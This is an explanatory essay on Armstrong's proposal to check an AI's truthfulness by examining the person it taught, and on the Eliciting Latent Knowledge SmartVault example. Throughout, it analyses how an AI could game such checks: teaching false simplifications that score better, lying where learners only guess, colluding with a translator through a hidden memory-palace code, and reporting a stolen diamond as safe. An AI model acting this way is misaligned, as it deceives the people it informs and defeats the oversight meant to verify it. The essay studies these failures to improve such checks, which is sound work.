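# How the limits of human learning restrict exams as a check on an AI's truthfulness

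## The exam proposal and the limit it runs into

Exam-verified truthfulness is evidence that an AI has told a person the truth, based on how well that person can then answer unseen questions on the subject. The idea comes from Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He described it in 2017 in three short posts on forums for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In his scheme, an AI earns its reward only if the person it has taught correctly answers a randomly drawn question. A false or unintelligible lesson makes a correct answer less likely, so the AI has a reason to be honest and clear.

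However, the check depends on how much the student can learn. People learn slowly and forget much of what they learn. An AI may know things that no person could take in before a decision is due, or that depend on concepts no person has. An exam gives no assurance that the AI is truthful about those things.

### True statements that leave people misinformed

Armstrong came to the problem from work on Oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. His earlier designs relied on either a very specific formal question or an indirect criterion of truth, and in *Humans as a truth channel* (2017) he looked for a more direct one. In the follow-up, *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017), he argues that getting a true output is conceptually easy, because designers can have the AI report some formal property of its own model of the world. It is harder to make sure that a person understands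 the report correctly.

A true report can be misleading or incomprehensible. Armstrong's example of a misleading report is an AI recommending a strategy because it will lower the incidence of cancer, without mentioning that this is because everyone will be dead. His example of an incomprehensible one says that the ratios among FtsZ, Pikachurin, C3-convertase and Von Willebrand Factor rise with the average electronegativity in the Earth's orbit. These are real proteins (from dividing bacteria, the retina, the immune system and clotting blood), and electronegativity measures how strongly an atom attracts electrons, but Armstrong thought the sentence would mean nothing to a layman and little more to an expert. A report can also have both faults. If designers have a good formal definition of "humans have cancer" but none of "humans are still alive", they can establish that a plan ends cancer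 but can't tell whether anyone survives it.

Human bias is also a problem, because a person prone to confirmation bias may hear an accurate account and come away with a wrong picture. Armstrong asked whether an AI should then say something inaccurate that leaves the person with a more accurate impression, and how anyone would measure such an impression.

The exam is his answer to the question about measurement. In a comment under *Humans as a truth channel*, he defines an AI's answer as truthful, or at least correctly informative, if the person can then answer questions about the subject reasonably well. Under this definition, truthfulness depends on what the listener comes to believe. The cancer statement is true but fails the test, because someone who had heard only that would wrongly expect people to be alive.

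### How the exam works

Armstrong started with the idea of an AI passing facts to another AI through a person. If the facts arrived intact, the person had presumably understood them. He saw at once that this fails, because a person can relay facts without understanding them, and the second AI could question the person at length (or, as he put it, dissect them) and infer the message for itself. Most of the design is meant to prevent this kind of shortcut.

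In one version of the proposal, the only machine is the teaching AI, which has learned something and must convey it to a person. If the exam had a dozen questions, the AI could drill the person in a dozen meaningless answers. No one could memorize billions of answers, so a person who could answer billions of questions would very probably have some way of working the answers out. But no one can sit an exam that long, so Armstrong proposes asking a single question, drawn at random from a very large set of *N* questions.

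If the person would answer a fraction *s* of the *N* questions correctly after the lesson, the chance that they answer the drawn question correctly is also *s*. The teaching AI has no information about which question will be drawn, so it can raise its expected reward only by raising *s*, which means preparing the person for the whole set. The set can be so large that even a machine could not store the answers as a list.

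This would be enough if people could understand the questions, but Armstrong expected that they usually could not, and that a typical question would resemble the FtsZ sentence. (Where people can understand the questions, he noted, the AI might as well answer them directly.) He therefore added a translating AI, whose only job is to reword the technical question so that the person is likely to understand it. He compared it to an invigilator who clarifies the wording of an exam paper. Both AIs are rewarded when the person answers correctly, which gives the translating AI a reason to word the question well, but also a reason to slip the person the answer.

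Armstrong deals with this by controlling what information each AI has. Both AIs start from the same prior *P*, a probability distribution over whatever is under study, such as what the world would look like if a certain event happened. Only the teaching AI then receives new evidence, which it uses to compute an updated distribution, the posterior *P'*. It tries to convey *P'* to the person through conversation. The translating AI still has only *P*, so it has no answer to leak. It also may not see, hear or converse with the person, because in a long conversation it could extract what the teaching AI had said, deduce the answer and pass it to the person. It writes its version of the question, and the person chooses yes or no.

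The choice of questions prevents two further problems. Every question in the set is close to 50-50 under *P*, so that a little extra evidence can tip it either way. If *P* already settled a question, a correct answer would be no evidence about the lesson, and the translating AI could hint at the answer from what it already knew. The new evidence might still push nearly all the questions towards "no", and the teaching AI could then skip the lesson and tell the person to say "no" every time. To prevent this, Armstrong includes the negation of every question in the set. Whatever the evidence is, half the correct answers are then "yes" and half are "no", so a person who always gives the same reply will be right exactly half the time.

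Holding an exam after every message would be cumbersome, so each message is followed by a surprise exam with only a small probability ε. Armstrong suggests about one in a thousand in his first post. This lowers the expected reward for a lesson from *s* to ε × *s*, but the lesson with the highest *s* still has the highest expected reward. As long as the teaching AI cannot tell when an exam is coming, it has the same reason to teach well every time. Because exams are rare, the person is mostly free to use what they have learned.

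One commenter on *Humans as a truth channel* worried that the AI could explain something easy and unrelated to reality, and the person would pass. Armstrong replied that the questions are fixed and neither AI chooses them. He said an answer could count as right if it was either accurate or accurate by the teaching AI's own estimate, *P'*. For questions about hypothetical events, *P'* may be the only standard available, and the exam then tests whether the person has learned what the AI believes. If *P'* is mistaken, a well-taught person will share the mistake and pass. The designers must also obtain *P'* from the AI by some formal means that it cannot falsify. Otherwise the AI could teach something false and supply a false *P'* that marks it as correct.

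### An invented example

A town wants to know what will happen to its lake if it keeps a sluice gate shut all year. The lake has 400 depth gauges around its shore. For each gauge and each day of the coming year, the designers write one question about whether the water will be above a certain mark. They choose the mark so that *P* gives even odds that the water will be above it. That makes 146,000 questions, or 292,000 with their negations, and questions that compare one gauge and day with another would add more than ten billion.

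The teaching AI receives a new survey of the lake bed, which the translating AI never sees. The survey shows a sandbar near the mill. With the gate shut, water will back up behind the bar from March to August, so levels will be higher than forecast north of the mill and lower than forecast south of it. For the rest of the year the bar makes little difference. The teaching AI explains this to a member of the town council in a few minutes.

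This time there is an exam, and the random draw produces a question about whether the depth at gauge 212 on day 140 will exceed 1.31 metres, which means nothing to the councillor. The translating AI has the gauges' locations and *P*'s prediction for each, so it rewrites the question as "Around 20 May, will the water at the footbridge north of the mill be higher than the old forecast?" The councillor remembers the sandbar, says yes, and is right. The translating AI could not have told her the answer, because its own estimate gave even odds.

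Suppose the sandbar rule gives the right answer to 90 per cent of the questions about March to August, but she has to guess on the other half of the year. She would then score about 70 per cent overall. If the teaching AI had told the story backwards, with high water in the south, she would have scored about 30 per cent. If it had read out the raw soundings from the survey, all of them true, she would have learned nothing and scored about 50 per cent. In this case the honest and intelligible lesson produces the highest score.

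### Questions that miss what matters

All the questions in the example are about depth. If the closed gate also caused sewage to collect at the intake for the town's drinking water, the councillor could score 100 per cent without learning about it. She would be like the person who learns only that cancer will disappear.

A commenter on *True understanding comes from passing exams* pointed out that asking a wider range of questions does not obviously help. If a structured method selects questions that cover the AI's prior thoroughly, most of the differences between *P* and *P'* will be insignificant to people. Someone who understands the broad picture may well be unable to answer such questions, and answering them correctly would not show awareness of the most important differences. Armstrong replied, "Your first point is indeed an issue, and I'm thinking about it."

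The same commenter doubted that two AIs could often share a prior and differ by one known piece of evidence. The designers could roll back a copy of the teaching AI to a time before it processed the evidence. But if the AI had later made another update that belonged in the prior, they would have to reconstruct a state it had never been in. Armstrong was less troubled by this because he thought the design now at least described the goal, and only the implementation remained.

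Another comment in the thread suggests having a third AI write the questions. It would earn reward when the translating AI put the odds near 50 per cent, when the teaching AI could answer correctly from *P'*, and when the person got the answer wrong. The comment adds that this is probably not quite right, because the questions should be hard but not impossible. An AI rewarded for the person's failures would favour questions that no lesson could prepare anyone for. Difficulty is also a poor guide to importance, since many hard questions are about trivial things.

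Armstrong (2017) returned to the problem in June with *Understanding the important facts*. He admits that the reward covers a great many variables, "most of the quite pointless from our perspective", so that air pressure in Antarctica counts alongside the presence of free humans. His remedy uses the exam's measure of understanding to define an accuracy-increasing statement as one that improves a person's understanding when they hear it. A person then understands the important facts about a real or hypothetical world if no short accuracy-increasing statement would radically change their view of how good that world is. For example, suppose an AI did not mention that everyone is under the influence of brain slugs. Anyone who would change their mind about that world on hearing this had not understood the important facts.

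True statements can also present a thing in the worst possible light, so Armstrong amended the definition to allow short statements that overturn the person's view, provided that further statements that increase accuracy would restore it. For example, the AI might add that brain slugs are a popular kind of hat in which people store backup memories.

This definition is attractive because nobody has to list in advance what matters. The person's own judgement of the world determines that. But it has several gaps. A statement counts only if it improves the person's answers, so the question set must already touch on the statement's subject. In the lake example, learning about the sewage would not improve answers about depth. The definition also includes no method for finding the statements that would change someone's mind. The amended version does not settle where the exchange ends, since a further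 truth about the hats might reverse the verdict again. And the word "short" excludes any fact that would change the person's mind but would take months to explain.

### The learnability ceiling

That last omission is an example of the learnability ceiling, the point beyond which an exam gives no assurance because the person cannot learn more in the time available. The councillor scored 70 per cent on one simple rule. With more lessons she might learn how particular bays depart from it, and reach 75 or 80. Each gain adds to the study time, meaning the hours a person needs to learn something well enough to answer unseen questions about it, and she can study only until the council has to vote.

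If the councillor cannot learn a certain set of facts, she will guess when a question about them comes up. She will be right half the time whether the teaching AI described the facts truthfully, described them falsely or left them out, so the AI's reward will be the same in each case. Armstrong's incentive for honesty therefore works only where a better lesson would improve the councillor's answers.

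A subject may lie above the ceiling for two separate reasons, and the posts contain an example of each. The FtsZ sentence is hard because its concepts are unfamiliar. The other example comes from a commenter on the copy of *True understanding comes from passing exams* that Armstrong posted on the Intelligent Agent Forum, a site for alignment research. The commenter struggled to think of questions that a machine could generate in bulk, that people could not understand as they stood, and that someone could still make understandable. The examples that came to mind met only the first two conditions. One of them gives a huge table of numbers describing the state of a system and asks whether the 2,356th parameter will exceed 21.783 after 746.892 units of time. A numerate reader can follow every word of that question, but the answer depends on more numbers than anyone can hold in mind.

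The translating AI helps somewhat with unfamiliar concepts but hardly at all with volume. It can replace "FtsZ" with a description of a protein that bacteria use to divide, as long as the description uses only things the person already knows. But if the AI relies on a machine concept, a category or pattern that may have no counterpart in human thought, there may be nothing to translate it into. This problem is called ontology mismatch: the AI's model of the world is not built from the things and categories people use. The question about the table of numbers is already in plain language. The person lacks a pattern that would make most of the table unnecessary, as the sandbar did for 400 gauges, and only the teaching AI can supply one, if one exists.

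The two sources can also substitute for each other. Someone with no concept of a sandbar would have to learn the lake as thousands of unrelated depths, so what looks like too much detail may be the effect of a missing concept. Teaching the concept would then reduce the amount to learn, but if the concept is itself very hard to learn, the person may be no better off.

Armstrong's design relies on one of these limits. He argues that "the frailty of human memory partially protects us" against drilling, and he makes *N* huge so that rote learning cannot succeed. The same weak memory keeps people from learning subjects that consist mostly of irregular detail. A student with perfect recall could cover far more of what the AI knows, but their pass would be weaker evidence of understanding.

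### Why a pass is only a necessary sign

Armstrong called passing exams "a necessary component of true understanding", but did not claim that exams capture all of it. He argued that they are necessary by asking what someone's improved understanding could consist of if it didn't help them answer any new questions. The argument is persuasive for an exam as a whole but less so for any single question, because the councillor understands the lake much better after the lesson and will still get some questions wrong.

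Passing the exam is not sufficient, and the posts and comments acknowledge most of the reasons. A guess is right half the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence. Commenters also suggested that a person might pass by using a memorised code or compressed table without understanding. The questions may omit what the person cares about most. The design also relies on a separate safeguard against an AI that alters the person's mind directly. The commenter with the table of numbers noticed this assumption, and *Humans as a truth channel* includes the proviso that the AI cannot "hack" the human.

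A failed exam is hard to interpret in a different way, because it indicates that the person did not understand the material but not why. The teaching AI may have lied or taught badly, or it may have given an honest and skilful lesson on something above the learnability ceiling. Anyone who treats failure as proof of dishonesty will reject honest accounts of difficult subjects and push the AI towards telling people only what is easy to learn.

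A year later, Armstrong still considered the underlying problem open. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, his March 2018 critique, examines the researcher Paul Christiano's plan to build capable AI by repeatedly combining a person with many AI assistants. In it, Armstrong wrote that "Truth-telling is not enough", because people can be manipulated with strictly true statements, and he described the problem of informative outputs as "unresolved". The following month, in *The limits of corrigibility*, a post on whether an AI can help its user and leave that user in control, he again wrote that ensuring an AI's answers are informative or accurate was an unsolved problem. He was more hopeful about this problem than about the rest of the subject, and thought that training on examples or formal methods might solve it.

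## What an exam shows in theory when the learner runs out of time

The councillor's score of 70 per cent in the lake example included both answers she had a reason for and plain guesses. A simple model separates the two and gives a rough idea of how much evidence a correct answer provides when the student can't learn most of a subject. The model's figures are illustrative.

### How many exams it takes to notice learning

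Suppose a person has learned a share *f* of the material, answers correctly on that share and guesses on the rest. Half the guesses are right, so the expected score is

*s* = *f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 1/2 + *f*/2

Someone who has learned 20 per cent of a subject scores 60 per cent on average, and someone who has learned 2 per cent scores 51. The councillor's 70 per cent corresponds to an *f* of 40 per cent. Ordinary exams work in much the same way. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, 2023) compares 21 ways of marking such questions, and in all of them the expected score rises in a straight line with what the examinee knows.

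A single exam provides little evidence of what the student has learned. If an observer thinks it equally likely that the student has learned a fifth of the material or none of it, one correct answer raises the probability that the student has learned a fifth from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent. If the alternatives are a fiftieth and none, the probability of a fiftieth rises to only 50.5 per cent.

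To tell learning from luck, the observer has to repeat the exam. A common standard allows a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a guesser for a learner and demands an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real learner. The formula for this is in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook. For a true score of 60 per cent it gives

[(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 152 exams

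The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the two tolerated risks, and 0.1 is the gap between 60 per cent and chance. At 51 per cent the gap is ten times smaller, so the observer needs about a hundred times as many exams. At Armstrong's rate of one surprise exam per thousand conversations, the observer needs a thousand times as many conversations as exams.

| Share learned | Expected score | Exams needed | Conversations |
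|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | about 23 | about 23,000 |
| 20% | 60% | about 150 | about 150,000 |
| 10% | 55% | about 620 | about 620,000 |
| 2% | 51% | about 15,500 | about 15.5 million |

A person who talked to the AI twenty times a day would need about 21 years to reach 150,000 conversations, and more than 2,000 years to reach 15.5 million. If the designers of a widely used AI pooled all its users' exams, they would reach these numbers quickly, but they would know only the average score. A pooled score of 60 per cent could mean that everyone had learned a fifth of their subject, or that a fifth of the users had learned everything and the rest nothing.

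The designers could instead ask one person many questions in one sitting. At a minute each, 152 questions take two and a half hours, but 15,500 take about 258 hours. Armstrong's single question is enough to create the incentive, but an observer who wants to know *s* still needs the whole sample. The incentive is also small. With one exam per thousand conversations, teaching someone 2 per cent of a subject earns the AI a hundred-thousandth of a reward more per conversation than teaching nothing. A perfect maximiser of expected reward would respond to that difference, but a system that learned by trial and error would have to detect it through the same noise as the observer.

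The model assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (Lord, 1974) calls this assumption "usually totally implausible", and Kanzow's review repeats the criticism, since most examinees have partial knowledge and make informed guesses. This matters little here if *f* measures how much better than chance a person's answers are. The model's omission of false beliefs is more serious. If the person has also learned a share *m* of the material wrongly, and answers those questions wrongly, the score becomes 1/2 + (*f* − *m*)/2. A score of 60 per cent could then come from a student who knows a fifth of the subject and is ignorant of the rest, or from one who has firm beliefs about everything and is wrong about 40 per cent of it.

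### Falsehoods that cost the AI nothing

Guesses score the same whatever the AI has said, so the exam does not penalise the AI for a false statement about material the learner has not learned. The councillor, for example, guesses about September to February. Suppose the levels in those months depend largely on a factory that draws water on an irregular schedule, but the teaching AI blames the rain. She cannot work out the depth at a given gauge on a given day from either explanation, so her expected score stays at 70 per cent. But the false explanation could change her vote on the factory's licence.

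A falsehood goes unpenalised only if it leaves her answers at chance. If the AI had told her that every gauge would be low all winter, and most were high, she would have applied the rule and lost marks. The assurance therefore covers the statements she can use to answer questions. Her overall score does not show which statements those are. The designers could find out by marking each topic separately, but they would need a full set of exams for each one. Marks of 90 per cent for March to August and 50 per cent for the other months would show where her learning stopped.

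### When a false simplification scores higher

The teaching AI also chooses what to teach, and its reward depends on what the student can answer when the study time runs out. For example, a subject's true theory might bring a student to 55 per cent on the exam after two hours of study and 95 per cent after a hundred, while a simpler, false theory brings her to 75 per cent after two hours and never any higher. If she has only two hours, the AI gets about a third more reward by teaching the false theory. This happens even if every answer is marked correctly, because three quarters of the answers she derives from the false theory are correct.

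If her score on the true theory climbed in a straight line, it would pass 75 per cent after 51 hours. With fewer hours, she would score higher by learning the simplification. In some subjects, extra hours would not raise her score enough. Giguère and Love (2013), in *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval*, studied predictions with uncertain outcomes, such as who will win a baseball game. They argue that people base such decisions on a few memories retrieved partly at random, which adds noise that training cannot remove and keeps performance below the best possible.

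Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a teacher who aims only at test scores will misrepresent the material. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014), 600 people learned to sort lines into two categories by length. Each person saw 20 lines with feedback and then sorted 60 without it. In the test, longer lines were more likely to belong to one category, and lines of middling length could easily belong to either. A computer program chose training lines to minimise the errors it predicted for a learner who retrieves few memories. It put all the lines far from the boundary and left out the ambiguous ones, which made the categories look more distinct than they were in the test. For such a learner, it predicted errors on 24.5 per cent of the test, against 33.2 per cent after training on a random sample. The people who saw its selection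 did do better than those who saw random samples.

One limit of the result is that the researchers, not the program, decided that every training line would carry the label for its side of the boundary. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, also objected that beating one random set did not prove such idealised training to be the best strategy for people. It need not be the best to create the incentive problem, because an AI that wants its students to pass has a reason to use it if it beats a representative sample.

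Many false simplifications are harmless. Newtonian mechanics is false as a full account of motion, but someone who uses it to design a bridge will make no measurable error. In satellite navigation, however, ignoring relativity would cause position errors of kilometres within a day. The harm depends on whether the theory fails in situations where the person will rely on it, and whether they know which situations those are.

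The exam is a poor test of this because every question counts the same. Suppose the AI tells the councillor that the lake will never reach the road, and this is true except on three nights in April. Those nights make up 1,200 of the 146,000 questions, or 0.8 per cent. Getting all of them wrong would hardly affect the AI's reward, but someone could drown as a result. Armstrong's definition of understanding the important facts separates the two cases fairly well. One short true sentence about the three nights would improve the councillor's answers and change her opinion of the plan, so she has not understood the important facts. No short sentence about relativity would change the bridge designer's opinion of the bridge.

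It would also help if the AI taught the simple theory and told the student that it is wrong about a quarter of the time. However, in a yes-or-no exam she would still do best to follow the theory on every question, so the warning would not raise her score. And if several false theories would all bring her to 75 per cent, the AI could teach whichever one suits some other purpose it has without lowering her score.

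A different way of marking could improve this. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) propose judging whether a person or machine understands a subject by its answers to a defined set of questions. It must get a passing grade and give no "ridiculous answers", but it may get some answers wrong and sometimes reply "I don't know". A marking scheme from 1923, included in Kanzow's review, gives one point for a correct answer, deducts three for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank. Under that scheme, the student who fully trusts the false theory averages 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 points per question. The student who has studied the true theory for two hours knows 10 per cent of the answers, leaves the rest blank and averages 0.10, which is now the higher score.

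A warning can also raise the score of a student taught the false theory. If that theory is always right on half the questions and no better than chance on the other half, an AI that told the student which half to trust would raise her average to 0.5. But these results depend on students recognising what they don't know. If the student of the true theory guessed instead of leaving blanks, she would average −0.80. Kanzow notes that people's willingness to guess depends on their personality as well as their knowledge, and recommends against deducting points in ordinary exams.

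### How many examples a rule needs

Learning theory has a way to compare how hard subjects are to teach without first measuring anyone's learning speed. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of well-chosen examples with which a teacher can single out any rule from a set of possible rules. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced it in a technical report whose journal version came out in 1995. In their model a rule, which they call a concept, sorts every case into yes or no. The learner begins with a set *C* of rules that could be true. A teaching sequence for a rule *c* is a list of cases with their correct answers that eliminates every rule in *C* except *c*. The teacher uses the shortest sequence available for each rule, and the longest of these shortest sequences is the teaching dimension:

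TD(*C*) = max over rules *c* in *C* of (min length of a teaching sequence for *c*)

A threshold rule takes about as few examples to teach as any rule can. Suppose the 400 gauges are numbered in order along the shore, and the water is high up to a certain gauge and low after it. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, uses a threshold to show how much a teacher can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. A learner who sees *n* random examples still has an error of about 1/*n*. A learner who chooses which cases to look at can halve the error each time, which would take about nine looks for 400 gauges. A teacher needs to show only two examples, the last high gauge and the first low one.

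The other extreme is an arbitrary table, in which the water at each gauge on each day could be high or low regardless of all the other entries. Every possible table is then in *C*. If the teacher leaves out one entry, two tables that differ only in that entry still fit what the learner has seen. So the teacher must show all 146,000 entries.

Most interesting subjects lie somewhere in between. The sandbar's main effect is high water along one stretch of shore for one range of dates, which resembles a rectangle when plotted by place and date. Goldman and Kearns prove that teaching a box in *d* dimensions takes 2 + 2*d* examples. A rectangle therefore takes six, two at opposite corners and four just outside the edges, and from these a learner can work out the answers to 146,000 questions.

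Possible exceptions can greatly increase the number of examples a learner needs. Goldman and Kearns consider a set containing the rule "always yes" and, for every case, a rule that says yes to everything except that case. One example, the exception itself, is enough to teach any rule that has one. To teach "always yes", the teacher has to show every case, because any case left out might be the exception. If the councillor needs to know that the lake will never reach the road, she too would have to see every case, even though the claim sounds simple.

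A student who trusts the teacher can learn that a rule has no exceptions without checking every case. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes a model called *recursive teaching*, which first sets aside the rules that are easiest to teach and then teaches the rest as if the easy ones had been ruled out. Here, it first sets aside every rule that has an exception, since a single example identifies each one. Only "no exceptions" is left, and that needs no examples. The student reasons that the teacher would have shown an exception if there were one. That is sensible when the teacher is cooperative, but the exam is meant for an AI that may not cooperate.

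The teaching dimension counts examples rather than study hours, and the learner it describes is unlike a person. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that the classic analysis assumes a learner who keeps track of every rule that still fits the examples. For a threshold, such a learner does best with two examples right next to the boundary. Patil and colleagues also trained some people on lines close to the boundary, and these people did worse in the test than those who had seen random lines, even though 97 per cent of all participants could tell which of the two lines nearest the boundary was longer. So the two examples that are best in theory may be bad ones for a person. A human teacher can also state a rule, which is often quicker than any list of examples if the student already understands the ideas in it.

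Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that some rules take exponentially many examples to teach, even though they have compact formulas built from "and" and "or". A short rule can therefore be hard to teach by example, which affects what a good exam score can show.

### Whether a huge question set forces understanding

In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Armstrong made the question set so large because the student would then need "some sort of compression or understanding or simplification". This is a good argument that rote learning would not be enough. If the lake were an arbitrary table and the councillor memorised 1,000 of its entries, she would know 0.7 per cent of the answers and, by guessing the rest, score 50.3 per cent. A high score on a very large set is good evidence that the subject has some regularity and that the student is using it.

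However, a large number of questions does not always mean a large amount of information. The answers to all ten billion questions that compare one gauge and day with another follow from 146,000 water levels, which a computer could store in about 300 kilobytes. The person could not memorise those levels, but the example shows that the size of the set rules out memorising a list of answers, not a shorter code from which someone can work them out.

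One commenter made this objection, asking why making questions easy to memorise should have anything to do with understanding. He suggested that the AI could instead teach the equivalent of a compressed lookup table that turns each reworded question into a probability. Armstrong replied that the table "has to run on a human mind", and that understanding helps people run such things. This is a reasonable reply if the person has to do the decompressing. Few people could unpack a zip file in their heads, or carry out the thousands of multiplications in a small neural network. A procedure that a person can follow must have only a few steps, involving things they can keep in mind, and a causal story about a sandbar fits that description better than most codes.

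The reply is weaker if a machine decompresses the information. Under the copy of *True understanding comes from passing exams* on the Intelligent Agent Forum, another commenter proposed a memory palace, in which people remember things by picturing them as objects in a familiar building. The teaching AI would compress its most useful information into a short string and have the person memorise it as a row of objects. The translating AI would then turn the question about FtsZ and electronegativity into something like "is the third object in the memory palace a warm color".

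In the lake example, the two AIs could share a code in which a red ball means high water north of the mill and low water south of it from March to August, and a blue ball means the reverse. The teaching AI tells the councillor to remember a red ball. The translating AI has not seen the survey and does not know which colour she has in mind, but it can reword every spring and summer question about the north as "Is the ball red?" or, if the question is negated, "Is the ball blue?" For questions about the south, it swaps the colours. She would score 70 per cent, the same as when she understood the sandbar, without knowing that the questions were about a lake. Armstrong's controls on information would not prevent this, because the translating AI never receives an answer and needs to know only the code.

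Armstrong at first doubted that such a scheme would work in most situations, then conceded that it could if the person was able and willing to use it. He considered it brittle because both AIs must know the exact sequence of objects, and suggested that making them less certain about each other might break it. He said "the big unknown" was whether memorised data would do better than something like real understanding with a billion questions or more.

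Theorists of machine teaching ran into the same problem much earlier. In the simplest version of the trick, which Simon and Telle (2026) describe in *Matching based Parameters*, teacher and learner agree on an order for all the rules and all the examples, and the teacher conveys the seventh rule by showing the seventh example. This would make the teaching dimension meaningless, so Goldman and Kearns count a lesson only if any learner who chooses a rule consistent with the examples would arrive at the right one. Simon and Telle report that some recent papers find a later condition against such collusion unnatural in certain applications, but an exam for an AI that nobody yet trusts is a poor place to relax it.

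Armstrong's design could similarly require that the lesson work with any competent translator. The designers could test this by having a separately built AI or a human expert reword some of the questions. The score of the councillor who knows about the sandbar would drop little, while the score of the one with the red ball would fall to 50 per cent. This test would rule out codes that depend on the translator, and the limits of the human mind would rule out most others. But those limits do not rule out a false theory that is simple enough for a person to learn in two hours and apply well.

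## Arguments about concepts that people do not have

The teaching dimension covers only rules that the learner can already consider. If the true rule is not among them, no number of examples will teach it. A person who lacks a concept may be such a learner. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) discuss this problem at length in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. Latent knowledge here is information that an AI uses in its calculations but does not include in its output.

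### The guarded diamond

In their example, an AI runs a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video they would like. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they must rely on the video. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, the video will look fine.

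To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the trick somewhere in its calculations. The researchers want to train another component, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. But people can mark its answers only in cases they understand, and two different reporters would get full marks in those cases. One translates the predictor's results into human terms. The other answers with whatever a person would conclude from the video. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when an honest answer is most useful.

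The researchers therefore look for ways to get correct answers in harder cases. They do this through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. They reject a method after one plausible failure, because they want a method that will work however capable AI becomes. Their counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would.

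### Teaching people new science

One of the builder's proposals is to have AI helpers teach people more about the world. The researchers represent a person's beliefs as a Bayes net, a network of variables (such as where the diamond is and whether the camera works) with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it. They imagine the predictor as another Bayes net. People improve their own nets by reading, arguing and experimenting, which the researchers call "doing science".

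Suppose a thief exploits a little-known fact about transistors to corrupt the vault's computer memory, under conditions that look harmless. People who have never heard of it will say that the diamond is safe. If AI helpers taught these people the fact, they could stage similar thefts themselves and train the reporter on the right answers. The researchers assume, for the sake of argument, that the helpers are honest and capable.

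The breaker replies that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than science. Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors. It can make any adjustment that improves the predictions, whether or not anyone could explain it, while science relies on changes that people understand. The researchers' example is AlphaFold, an AI that predicts how proteins fold. Training a stronger version of it might take far fewer resources than training a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

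The researchers want a safeguard that takes only slightly more computation than building the AI without one. With so little extra computation, the helpers might teach people a great deal and still not get to the fact that the thief exploits.

The argument shows only that explaining could take more work than predicting, not that it usually does. If it does, an exam requires the teaching AI to use computation to find an explanation of what it already knows, and the person must then spend hours learning that explanation. Faster computers would speed up only the search for the explanation.

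### Adopting the machine's model directly

If science is too slow, people might skip it and adopt the best predictive model directly. The researchers describe a speculative method for this called imitative generalization. It would search through possible changes to a person's Bayes net, estimate how well the person would predict events after each change, and choose the change that gives the best predictions. Ideally the search would add variables for how transistors behave and leave "diamond" and "robber" in place, so that people could answer the old questions with better knowledge.

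But the net that predicts best may not include the concept of a diamond. This ontology mismatch is also a problem for the exam. Someone who adopted such a net could predict every frame of the video and still not know whether the diamond was in the room.

Some mismatches would be easy to overcome. If the net records what is at each point in space, a short program could search the points for the diamond. A net that described only the fields of fundamental physics would need a much longer translation, from fields to atoms, then to solid objects, then to the diamond. The researchers doubt that physical mismatches like these are likely. They also imagine an AI that predicts society from unfamiliar principles about memes, without representing what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's categories are neither finer nor coarser than human ones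 and may have no short explanation. They give the example of existing large language models, in which people can recognise some structures and computations but not many others.

The researchers think people could still make progress. They compare the situation to being handed the code of a simulation that contains our own world, along with a program that displays the result as video. Humanity might need tens of thousands of years to discover that code by experiment. People who had the code and could watch it run might need "a mere few years" to correctly match its variables to everyday things, after which their understanding might "click into place".

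This hope has some basis. A codebreaker who finds the right key usually knows it, because a wrong key turns most of the message into nonsense. But in the vault example, the reporter that tells people what they would conclude from the video always gives a plausible answer, so it would seem right too. The researchers are not satisfied with the hope either, and want a description of how people would recognise a correct correspondence in any net they might receive. Even if people could recognise one, a few years is too long for most decisions that an exam is meant to inform.

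### An exam on what the camera shows

Armstrong's exam needs questions with formal definitions, so that the designers can mark the answers without relying on anyone's judgement. If the AI's model has no variable for the diamond, the designers cannot look up the answer to a question about it. They can still ask about instrument readings, as in the lake exam.

Suppose the questions are all about what the vault's camera will show, and a thief has replaced the diamond with a picture. The teaching AI could tell the owner about the picture, or it could tell her that the diamond is safe. In both cases she will correctly predict what the camera shows, and the AI will earn the same reward. In the lake example, the AI was not penalised for a falsehood about the factory because the councillor could not use it to answer any questions, whereas here the owner uses the falsehood to answer every question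 correctly.

The designers could catch the thief with the picture by adding other sensors, or by asking what someone would find on opening the display case. But Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on extra sensors, because an AI that is good enough at planning may find a way around those too.

### Familiar questions with unfamiliar reasons

A person may understand a question but lack the concepts needed to understand the reason for its answer. For example, Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI whose model includes viruses. The question "Will the guests at Friday's party fall ill?" is already in plain language, so the translating AI has nothing to reword. The guests' doctor needs a reason from which to work out the answer, and the teaching AI has to supply it.

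The teaching AI might be able to teach the doctor about viruses. If there is no time for that, it could say that miasma gathers wherever sick people have been. The doctor would then be right about most parties, but probably wrong about whether perfuming the room would protect the guests or whether washing their hands would help. A good exam would include many questions about what would happen if people acted differently, because a false reason can predict what usually happens well and still fail when someone intervenes.

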